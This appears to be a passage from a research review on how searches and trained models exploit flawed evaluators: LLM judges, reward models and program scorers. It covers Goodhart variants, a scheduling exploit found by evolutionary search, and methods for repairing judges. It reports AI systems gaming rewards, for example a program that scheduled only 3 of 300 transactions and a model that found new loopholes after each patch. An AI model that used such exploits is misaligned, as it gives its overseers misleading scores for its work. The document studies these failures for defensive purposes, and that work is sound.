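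### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

Independent sampling can fool an evaluator, but searching over generations might do so more often or more efficiently. The most thorough comparison of efficiency comes from Oved and colleagues, who studied searches for computer programs. They ran three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of each method on each task (600 in all) and 200 proposals per run. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task from a prompt that contained only the task description.

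Two of the tasks were mathematical: packing circles into a square and spreading points out in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem). The others were scheduling requests to a language model (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers (Cloudcast) and scheduling database transactions. GPT-5 mini wrote all the programs in the main experiment.

Samples are cheaper than proposals, so at equal token cost sampling got about six times as many attempts. The table shows how far the best evolved program outscored the best sampled one, as a range across the three methods and after the researchers had removed programs that exploited the scorer:

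| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% |
| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% |
| Transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% |
| PRISM | under 1% | under 1% | 6 to 15% |

At equal token cost, evolution's advantage over sampling was at most 5 per cent on 12 of the 15 task-method pairs, and sampling was slightly ahead on one of those. On the other three pairs, which all used the Heilbronn task, evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent. Oved and colleagues explain that further edits to a good program keep improving it on Heilbronn, while on the other tasks a new sample does almost as well as an edit.

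The value of generations depends on the model that writes the candidates as well as on the task. The results in the last column come from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three. With Gemini, evolution won by more than 5 per cent on all nine pairs. It won by more than half on Cloudcast, where there had been almost no difference with GPT-5 mini.

The main comparison also stops early, because the pool of samples ran out after 28 to 48 million tokens. By then the evolutionary searches had used only about a fifth of their total and their scores were still rising, while doubling the number of samples added between 0 and 3.6 per cent. The margins in the table are therefore lower bounds.

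A small percentage lead can also be a large improvement. In circle packing, the score is the sum of the circles' radii, and the best known values are about 2.636. A 4 per cent lead is about 0.1, while reported records differ by around 0.0001. When the goal is to fool a judge, the best score matters less than how many searches find an input that does so, which this comparison doesn't measure.

### The exploit that only evolution found

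Before the researchers removed the exploits, AdaEvolve appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 on transaction scheduling. Its winning program was the one that placed 3 of 300 transactions. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper, explain the flaw. The scorer used three workloads of 100 transactions each, and checked that a schedule didn't repeat a transaction but not that it included them all. The score was

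1,000,000 / (1 + time needed to finish)

Scheduling one transaction per workload cut the time to 46 units, for a score of 21,277. The best complete schedule in the companion paper took 227 units and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the flaw less, dropping about 45 transactions from one workload and scoring 4,973.

When Oved and colleagues removed programs that skipped transactions, AdaEvolve's advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. Almost all of the apparent benefit of evolution on this task came from exploiting the scorer.

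The exploit is some evidence that generations can find errors that sampling misses. A factor of 5.06 implies that the best independent sample scored about 4,200, so none of the samples had found the three-transaction schedule. But AdaEvolve found it in only two of 40 runs, counting copies within a run's archive as one discovery. AdaEvolve made 8,000 proposals, as many as there were independent samples. If the two methods had been equally likely to find the exploit, there would still have been a one in four chance that both discoveries came from AdaEvolve.

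The exploit also did not need a long search. AdaEvolve reached its best score on this task by iteration 40 of 200, so running more separate searches was more useful than running each one for longer. A run picked at random had a 5 per cent chance of being one of the two that found the exploit, and ten runs picked at random had a 44 per cent chance of including at least one. A researcher who ran the search once would probably have concluded that the scorer was sound.

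The frequency of exploits also varied widely between scorers. On PRISM, the top program in 22 of 120 runs answered only a small fraction of the requests, and the researchers needed a separate check to exclude such programs. On the two mathematical tasks, whose scorers checked the output properly, no run ended in an exploit. With Gemini, none of the 118 transaction-scheduling winners the researchers checked skipped any transactions.

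All of these scorers were ordinary programs, so the results don't carry over directly to LLM judges. A program with a missing check accepts the same invalid output every time, and adding the check fixes it. A judge's errors vary with the wording and sometimes from one call to the next. A judge might have more weaknesses than a program, which would make it easier to find one by independent sampling, or it might reward many small features that add up, which would favour generations.

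### Does the search need a population?

If building on winners does help, simple hill climbing may be enough. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, had a language model write 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, kept the winner and repeated. They compared this with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program, using the same number of model responses for each method.

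Hill climbing did better on circle packing. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the methods didn't differ significantly, and each had a run that reached the same top score. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, hill climbing found the best solutions, although repeated sampling also had a high average. Each method had only three runs per problem. Beck and colleagues tried adding archives, combinations of solutions and ways of encouraging diversity, and found them unnecessary.

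The researchers' repeated sampling is a better control than writing each program from scratch, because it makes edits as the iterative search does but doesn't build on the best results. The results support keeping the best candidate on some problems, but they don't show that a genetic algorithm is needed. They also provide little evidence about inputs that fool LLM judges, because the researchers had seen programs exploit the scorers and added checks to prevent it.

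### An experiment that would settle it for judges

A direct test would take one fixed judge and a set of answers whose quality people can verify, then give each of four methods 1,000 judge calls per answer:

- Fresh answers: write 1,000 new answers and keep the best.
- Single edits: make 1,000 separate edits to the original answer and keep the best.
- Unselected chains: make 50 chains of 20 random edits, keep every edit, and pick the best of the 1,000 versions at the end.
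- Generations: make 50 edits to the current answer, pass on the best, and repeat for 20 generations.

In the last three methods, the same model would make the edits with the same instructions. If single edits fooled the judge as often as generations did, building on the winners would be unnecessary. If unselected chains did as well as generations but single edits did worse, the benefit would come from accumulating edits rather than from selecting among them along the way. Generations would have to clearly beat both to show that selecting in every round helps.

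Researchers would score each winning answer again, record the judge's token probabilities, and have people grade the answer without seeing the judge's scores, to check whether it deserved them. Each method would need many runs, because it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 5 per cent of runs.

A second version should give the methods equal total tokens, including the judge's. In Oved and colleagues' experiments, a proposal averaged about 28,000 tokens and a sample about 5,000. If each judge call used another 5,000 (an invented figure), the totals would be 33,000 and 10,000, and the same budget would allow about three samples per proposal instead of nearly six.

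## Are the winning inputs far from ordinary text, and why is the judge wrong about them?

A search can end in a wrong high score for two reasons, whether it uses generations or independent samples. It may have reached an input unlike anything developers trained or tested the judge on, where a usually reliable judge fails. Or it may have stayed among ordinary answers and exploited a mistake the judge often makes. Developers can find the second kind of mistake by testing the judge on ordinary answers, but those tests reveal little about inputs nobody has tried.

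### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes both problems as forms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the score is quality plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it. Every imperfect measure has this problem. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The judge may have learned a simplified rule that works only in ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

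Two invented judges show the difference. The noisy judge's score is an answer's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The word-counting judge gives one point per 100 words. Its score is exactly right up to 300 words, because each 100 words of useful detail adds one point of quality. Beyond 300 words there is no more useful detail to add, and each further 100 words lowers the quality by one point.

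| Score | Average quality, noisy judge | Quality, word-counting judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 |

The noisy judge's scores overstate quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. The word-counting judge would make no errors in any test on answers of up to 300 words, yet a search that pushed answers to 600 words would end with a quality of zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares these two forms of Goodhart's law to interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

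### Why the tail of the error matters

The noisy judge stays useful at high scores because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that half of all answers are good, with a quality of 2, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. To score 10, a bad answer needs an error of 10 and a good one needs an error of 8. The chance that a high-scoring answer is good depends on how much rarer the larger error is:

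| Distribution of the error | Chance that the answer is good, at a score of 10 | At a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 88% | almost 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, density falling as 1/error⁴ | 71% | 52% |

Under this power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 98, so a score of 100 is nearly useless as evidence of quality. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

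In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that the quality of the best-of-n winner depends on how the judge's errors are distributed, assuming that quality has a limit and that the errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, the winner keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors the improvement levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors the winner's quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer.

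When a model is trained on a reward, a KL penalty is meant to keep it near its original behaviour, where the reward model is fairly reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward has a heavy tail, there is a model with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like. If true quality has a light tail, such a model can be no better than the original.

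The proof takes the answers with a reward above a threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is originally 1/t³ and c is 5. At a threshold of 1,000, one answer in 200 now exceeds it, the average reward rises by about 7.5, and the divergence is 0.07 nats. At a threshold of a million, one answer in 200,000 exceeds it and the average reward still rises by about 7.5, but the divergence falls to 0.00014 nats.

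If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no maximum, then true quality rises without limit as the penalty loosens.

To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, but their distribution was harder to classify on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The researchers then used a gradient-guided search to find high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts, but its probability under that model was only about e^−1340. A model that returned this string 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points.

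The theorem proves that a harmful model exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny share of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. They suggest that a link between the two may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though open reward models look light-tailed.

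### Harm without a heavy tail

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when quality and error are both normal but correlated. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, average quality is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If quality varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and quality keeps rising with the score. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less quality. This judge gives its most generous errors to its worst answers, and a search can exploit that without finding anything unusual.

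Normal errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad answers. The highest score then tends to go to a bad answer with a big error, and Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the judge still ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly.

Scores from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But the bound doesn't protect against best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so squeezing them all into the range from 0 to 1 would leave the same answer on top.

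### Does greater distance mean greater danger?

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi examines whether a search becomes more dangerous as it moves further from a model's usual answers. The paper covers three ways of using a judge's score: training a model's weights, selecting among its answers and revising its prompt. All three change how often the system returns each answer, so Wahi measures the distance between the old and new behaviour as a KL divergence, d. The concern is the gap between the average score and the average true quality.

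Suppose that the gap at distance d never exceeds some limit ε(d), and that this limit never falls as d grows. A method that can move at most a distance D then has a gap of at most ε(D). This follows almost immediately from the assumption, and the hard part is finding a useful ε for a real judge. A more concrete version requires only that the judge's errors on single answers lie within a range of width M:

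change in the gap ≤ M × √(d / 2)

If M is 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change the gap by at most 0.1. Choosing the best of four samples, with a divergence of up to 0.64 nats, allows a change of up to 0.56. For the best of 1,000, the formula gives a limit of 1.7, which is useless because the gap can't change by more than 1 anyway.

Even where the limit is useful, it doesn't show which method is more vulnerable. In Wahi's counterexample, a model gives three worthless answers with equal probability, and the judge scores the second 1 and the others 0. Method A changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 nats. Method B changes them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Although A's divergence is about 20 times B's, A lowers the gap between the judge's average score and the true one from 0.33 to 0.15, while B raises it to 0.40, because only B makes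 the wrongly scored answer more likely.

Wahi's second example has five possible answers and two judges. One judge overrates two rare, poor answers, which make up 4 per cent of the model's output. The other overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of it. Applying best-of-n to Wahi's numbers gives these average true qualities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Samples | Judge that overrates rare answers | Judge that overrates a common answer |
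|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A rare error in the judge does little harm until the search is strong enough to find it, and the judge looks helpful at first. A common error does harm immediately. The numbers are artificial, so they show what is possible rather than how real judges behave.

### Measuring strangeness

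Perplexity, the usual measure for text, is

e^(−average log probability per token)

with the probabilities taken from a language model. Because it is an average, a short burst of nonsense can disappear in a long text. Adding eight very unlikely tokens (e^−12 each) to a 200-token summary with a perplexity of 20 raises it only to about 28. Adding them to a 20-token reply raises it to about 260. Raina and colleagues call perplexity promising for spotting their four-word phrases, but how well it works must depend partly on the length of the text.

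Judges can also be wrong about text that is unusually predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the judges tested preferred answers with lower perplexity, and it describes this preference as unfairly strong. A filter that flags high perplexity would miss this error. Perplexity doesn't explain every bias, though. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that its correlation with one judge's preferences was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

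Similarity to the original answer measures how much a search has changed the text, but not whether the result is unusual. A complete rewrite can still be ordinary text, and the null model's reply has no original to compare it with.

KL divergence compares whole distributions of answers, so it can miss rare extremes, as in Kwa and colleagues' construction. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Rényi divergence instead. Both measures use the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. KL averages the logarithms of these ratios. The order-2 Rényi divergence averages the ratios first and then takes the logarithm, which gives a huge ratio much more weight. When the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1,000 to a million, KL falls from 0.07 to 0.00014 nats, but the Rényi divergence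 rises from about 10 to 17.

The number of edits a prompt optimiser makes is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may change it very little.

None of these measures directly shows whether an input is off-distribution, because none compares the input with the judge's own training and validation data. Outsiders rarely have those data, so they usually have to use another language model to estimate how ordinary the text is.

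### Strange winners and ordinary ones

By eye, the findings fall into two groups, with a mixed case between them:

| Group | Input | Evidence of the evaluator's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strange | Evolved images | Probability of the label |
| Strange | Null model's constant reply | Probability of choosing the reply |
| Strange | Flawed proofs with up to 100 added tokens | Estimated probability of success |
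| Mixed | Summaries and replies with a four-word phrase | None, only average scores |
| Ordinary | Solutions padded with extra checking steps | Probabilities that steps are correct |
| Ordinary | BITE's restyled answers | None |
| Ordinary | Explanations with copied vocabulary | None, only pass or fail |

We can estimate how confident the judge was in the null model from the win rates that Zheng and colleagues report. AlpacaEval 2.0's raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring a model, and its discrete win rate is the share of verdicts the model wins. With the search, the null model's raw win rate was 76.9 per cent and its discrete win rate was 84.0 per cent. In the verdicts it won, the judge's average probability of preferring it must therefore have been between 82 per cent, if the judge was nearly undecided whenever the null model lost, and 92 per cent, if the judge was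 certain whenever it lost.

Most of the evidence that judges make confident errors comes from strange inputs. That may only reflect what the researchers recorded, since BITE's judges could have been just as confident about restyled answers.

### Extreme inputs or a common bias?

Extremal Goodhart explains a judge's error when the judge does well on ordinary inputs and its mistakes there don't predict its mistake on the winning input. The evolved digits fit this description because the classifier misread fewer than 1 per cent of real digits but was almost certain that nonsense images were digits. The null model's reply fits too, because its layout makes the judge misidentify what it is comparing. Manheim and Garrabrant would also call the reply adversarial Goodhart, since people with a different goal designed it, but they note that adversaries can work by causing extremal effects.

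Gui and colleagues may have found a case in which the judge erred on ordinary answers. They had the reward model Tulu choose among up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When they gave it the answers without the questions, in a different chat layout, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points as the number of answers rose from 4 to 256. Accuracy did not clearly fall when they hid the questions but kept the usual layout, so the unfamiliar layout may have caused the drop.

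For BITE, a common bias towards longer answers probably explains much of the result. Gao and colleagues explain that if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, which works until somebody selects for length itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure "causal Goodhart" when somebody changes the feature directly. The copied vocabulary probably worked in the same way, since sound compliance explanations often contain the standard terms. Padding a solution works simply because adding high-scoring steps raises the average score.

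Reward models can make serious errors even on ordinary, unedited answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 sampled answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the average answer. Selecting programs with one reward model, InternLM2-7B, lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with picking a program at random. The other 59 combinations showed no such failure, so the problem is not general.

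A winner can also be extremely rare without being a case of extremal Goodhart. In the twenty-feature example, sampling would almost never produce the winner, but the judge rewards each of its features exactly as it does in an ordinary answer. The winner gains 4 points, as the judge's bias on ordinary answers predicts. A gain of 8 would have meant that the judge behaves differently at the extreme. Researchers could check this on real judges by measuring how much each edit adds to the scores of ordinary answers, then comparing the sum with the winner's gain when rescored.

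Good results on ordinary samples don't rule out an extremal failure, because a test with 100 samples will almost certainly miss a fault that affects only the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers.

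## Does repairing the judge stop the search from succeeding?

A search can find faults that tests on ordinary answers miss, and developers can use those faults to repair the evaluator. The repair loop has three steps:

1. Search for fooling inputs.
2. Train the evaluator on them, or rewrite its instructions.
3. Search again from fresh starting answers, using the repaired evaluator's scores.

Checking only that the old inputs no longer work is a poor substitute for the third step, because the repaired judge may have other weaknesses. For example, a first search against the judge that adds 0.2 points for each of twenty surface features might stop after finding five of them, for a gain of 1 point. If the developer then removes the judge's preference for those five, the old answer gains nothing, but a new hill climb would collect the other fifteen in about 66 trials, for a gain of 3 points. Such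 weaknesses can remain after many repairs. A new search still fooled the fifteenth retrained digit classifier with a median confidence of 99 per cent.

### Training on the exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write answers that a reward model overrates. Having people check every answer would be expensive, so they used a second reward model as a rough measure of quality. With both models' scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attacker's reward is

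R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ minus a large constant otherwise

where R₁ is the score from the target model and R₂ is the score from the second model. The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns the attacker 21.5. An answer that scores 1.5 on both earns −13.5, because it may really be good.

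The formula's unequal weighting of the two models and its threshold both matter. In a test with a simulated gold standard, the full method succeeded on 93 per cent of prompts. Weighting the models equally cut this to 16 per cent, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

The attack also worked on three large reward models. For each model, people compared about 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the answer that the model had scored lower in 100 per cent of pairs for Skywork 27B, 83 per cent for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79 per cent for Nemotron 340B. The exploits were different for each model: repeating the prompt, putting gibberish in the middle of a long text, and leaving out punctuation. When Llama 405B, rather than people, checked the attacks on the 70B model, it confirmed only 24 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the same answers may fool a judge used as a check.

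To repair the reward model, the researchers paired each exploit with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the exploits were too similar.

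This test is adaptive but narrow. The repaired models were small ones that the researchers had trained themselves, and DeepSeek-R1 rather than people checked the new attacks. The attack also searches only for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any answer that both overrate. When the researchers used a repaired model to train a language model in the normal way, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an unrepaired one. This gain is useful, but it suggests that the repair delays the problem instead of removing it.

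In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) let the reward model guide the search more directly. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model trained to prefer bad answers. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the program picks one that the reward model scores highly, favouring likelier tokens to keep the text fluent. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. REFORM also does the reverse, steering a well-behaved model towards good answers with low scores.

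The program makes these variants only for the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, on the theory that those pairs influence it most. The corrected pairs enlarge the training set by 10 per cent. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the repaired model on answers that another model had padded, repeated, misspelled or partly capitalised. On average, its accuracy fell less than the original's, though it did slightly worse on capitals. The repair therefore carried over to some new inputs, but these changes were fixed in advance, and a guided search might still find others that fool the model. The researchers also trained language models against the repaired reward model, which does put pressure on its scores, and Gemini rated the resulting answers slightly less harmful. They stopped one of these runs early, which limits the pressure.

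Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a repaired reward model in a full new training run, and the result was much less encouraging. The model scored replies from a simulated counsellor and was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In an earlier run, the researchers had identified 20 habits that the model seemed to encourage, such as stacking several questions in one reply. They made about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the worse one had at least one of these habits, added them to the original 30,000 examples and retrained the model.

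They then retrained the counsellor from scratch. As before, its reward kept rising while its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, rose and then fell. This time it learned mostly different habits.

The way they chose the better replies may be partly to blame. Each reply had to show none of the known habits and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. That rule would also favor replies that matched the old model's unnoticed preferences, and so train the new model to share them.

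### Rewriting the rubric

Revising an LLM judge's instructions can also repair it. This is cheaper than retraining and leaves a text people can read. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used GEPA to revise the rubric of a small judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. The true outcomes were known, so the optimiser could select rubrics that led the judge to agree with them. On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 17.3 per cent of failures with a generic rubric and 11.5 per cent with the revised one.

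The paper describes this as roughly halving the errors, but the reduction is a third and comes from only three cases. The test cases also stayed the same, and no one searched for new failures that the revised rubric would pass.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) includes such a search. An adversary looks for an answer that scores well under a rubric without deserving to, the system patches the rubric, and the adversary tries again. The adversary found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases (84 per cent), and a second round patched those too. Most often, the exploit contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised, which is hard to prevent because a rubric can't list every possible mistake. After repair, the honest answer led on 33 per cent of the tasks concerned, up from 0.1 per cent.

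More rounds of repair don't necessarily stop the search from succeeding. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a longer experiment in which a model exploited loopholes in simulated rules, in areas such as drug patents and credit cards, while the system patched them. The model was still finding new loopholes at the end of 100 iterations, although its best scores had come early. Many patches prohibited the visible wording of an exploit, and the model complied with the new wording while using the same mechanism. The experiment patched rules rather than judges, but adding a prohibition to a judge's rubric could fail in the same way.

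### Repairing the evaluator while the search runs

If a model finds new exploits whenever developers repair the old ones, they could keep repairing throughout training. Baldo and colleagues do this with penalties. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may describe one bad habit that the reward model appears to encourage. A judge then checks every new answer for the habits on the list:

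reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the answer

An answer that scores 2.0 but has three of the habits therefore gets 0.5. The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it. Like the automatic checks in Wahi's optimiser, a penalty can only block something that has already been described, but here the list of penalties grows as the model changes.

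The researchers trained one model on counselling and another on short stories, for 200 steps each. These are their scores on separate benchmarks:

| Task | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced the decline, but both final scores are still below the best ones.

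GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the main counselling results, so the model might just have learned what GLM 5.2 scores highly. But the final score was also higher with penalties when Kimi K3 was the grader, at 4.06 compared with 3.54 without them.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises more of the scoring system. It starts with an LLM judge and a fixed rubric. Every five steps, a designer model looks for faults in recent scores and proposes several repairs, which can change the criteria, the way the judge turns them into a score, or the way the program combines scores. For example, if the judge gives high marks to essays with invented statistics, one repair might add a criterion about evidence and another might subtract points for each unsupported figure. The program rescores the same stored answers under each repair and keeps the one that best corrects the faulty scores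 without disturbing the sound ones. If none helps, it changes nothing.

The comparison covered four other reward systems, with the same training data and the same judge model. Exploit rates are the percentage of answers with known tricks, and quality is the average score from three other judges:

| Reward system | Writing, exploit rate | Writing, quality | Role-play, exploit rate | Role-play, quality |
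|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7 | 54.9 | 6.1 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric | 13.8 | 56.3 | 7.4 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each question | 14.7 | 56.5 | 8.5 | 60.0 |
| Criteria added during training | 11.0 | 56.2 | 9.6 | 59.6 |
| Criteria written for each comparison | 10.1 | 56.4 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5 | 57.0 | 5.3 | 65.7 |

EvoRS was the only system that lowered the exploit rate below its starting level. Its advantage in quality was large for role-play and small for writing. The researchers finalized the list of exploits before the comparison and checked answers against it without knowing which system had produced them. This makes the comparison fair, but any exploit not on the list would go uncounted.

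The most informative control used the final version of the EvoRS reward system, with all its repairs, unchanged from the start of a new run. Quality was only 56.3 for writing, about the same as with one fixed rubric, and 60.6 for role-play, slightly below its level before training. The model may have found remaining weaknesses in the final version, or that version may have suited the answers of a nearly trained model and been a poor guide for an untrained one. Li and colleagues conclude that the system has to keep changing, and either explanation would support that.

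### Ensembles and panels

Another repair, using several evaluators, doesn't require finding any exploits first. It works if the evaluators make different mistakes. Suppose one of five reward models gives an exploit a score of 5 and the others give it 0, while all five give an honest answer 0.8. The exploit has the higher mean, 1.0 to 0.8. But if we subtract the standard deviation from each mean, which is 2 for the exploit and 0 for the honest answer, the honest answer wins, 0.8 to −1.0. If all five models give the exploit a 2, no way of combining the scores will help.

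Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task from five base models that differed only in their pretraining random seed. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. Yet when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different base models disagreed more than half the time.

When an ensemble of five reward models that differed in these ways chose among several summaries, a larger reward model rated its choice above an ordinary summary 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent when all five came from the same base model and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. The way the ensemble combined the scores made little difference.

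Reinforcement learning against the ensemble still found errors that every member shared. Roughly half of a chatbot's answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the training data. Summaries doubled in length in one task, but in another that rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this left fewer details to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from their training data. A search ends up at such outputs, where the members' agreement is misleading.

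Panels of LLM judges have the same problem even on ordinary inputs. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If 5 per cent of essays fooled a whole grading panel in this way, 20 random essays would include one on average, with no need for a search.

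*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. A panel still makes a search harder, as the panel of three image classifiers did, but adding similar judges soon stops helping.

### Which repairs faced a new search?

A repair could also make the evaluator worse at its normal job, so the table sets each method's adaptive test beside its accuracy on ordinary data, in per cent:

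| Repair | Did a new search adapt to the repaired evaluator? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Yes, with the same attack | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| REFORM, first dataset | Only through ordinary training | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| REFORM, second dataset | Only through ordinary training | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Counselling model, retrained | Yes, in a full training run | 78.5 | 78.6 |
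| Patched rubrics | Yes, after each patch | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| GEPA rubric | No | – | No significant change |
| Evolving penalties | Yes, throughout training | – | – |
| EvoRS | Yes, throughout training | – | – |
| Ensemble of five | Yes, by reinforcement learning | – | – |

For the last three, the researchers measured the quality of the trained model's answers instead.

Repair hardly reduces ordinary accuracy. REFORM's losses were 3 and 9 answers out of 512, which could easily be chance. But when Shihab and Afrin repaired a process reward model, its scores became inflated even as its rankings improved, and a new search still fooled it on a few problems. Repair can also take considerable computing time. Bukharin and colleagues used 672 GPU hours for two rounds of attack and repair, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

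High accuracy on ordinary data is no evidence that a repair worked. The counselling reward model was about 78.5 per cent accurate before and after retraining, and the language model exploited it both times.

The main disagreement in the results is that one retrained reward model resisted a new attack and the other did not. The two attacks searched for different things. Bukharin's attacker needed an answer that a second reward model scored very low, such as gibberish, and a reward model can probably learn to reject gibberish from 1,000 examples. The counselling model could use anything that raised its reward, including habits that are harmless in a single reply. Beginning one reply with "Okay" is fine, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect that most of the others begin the same way. Retraining on pairs of single replies may therefore be a poor way to correct this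 kind of exploit.

A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since a handful of runs can easily miss a rare exploit.
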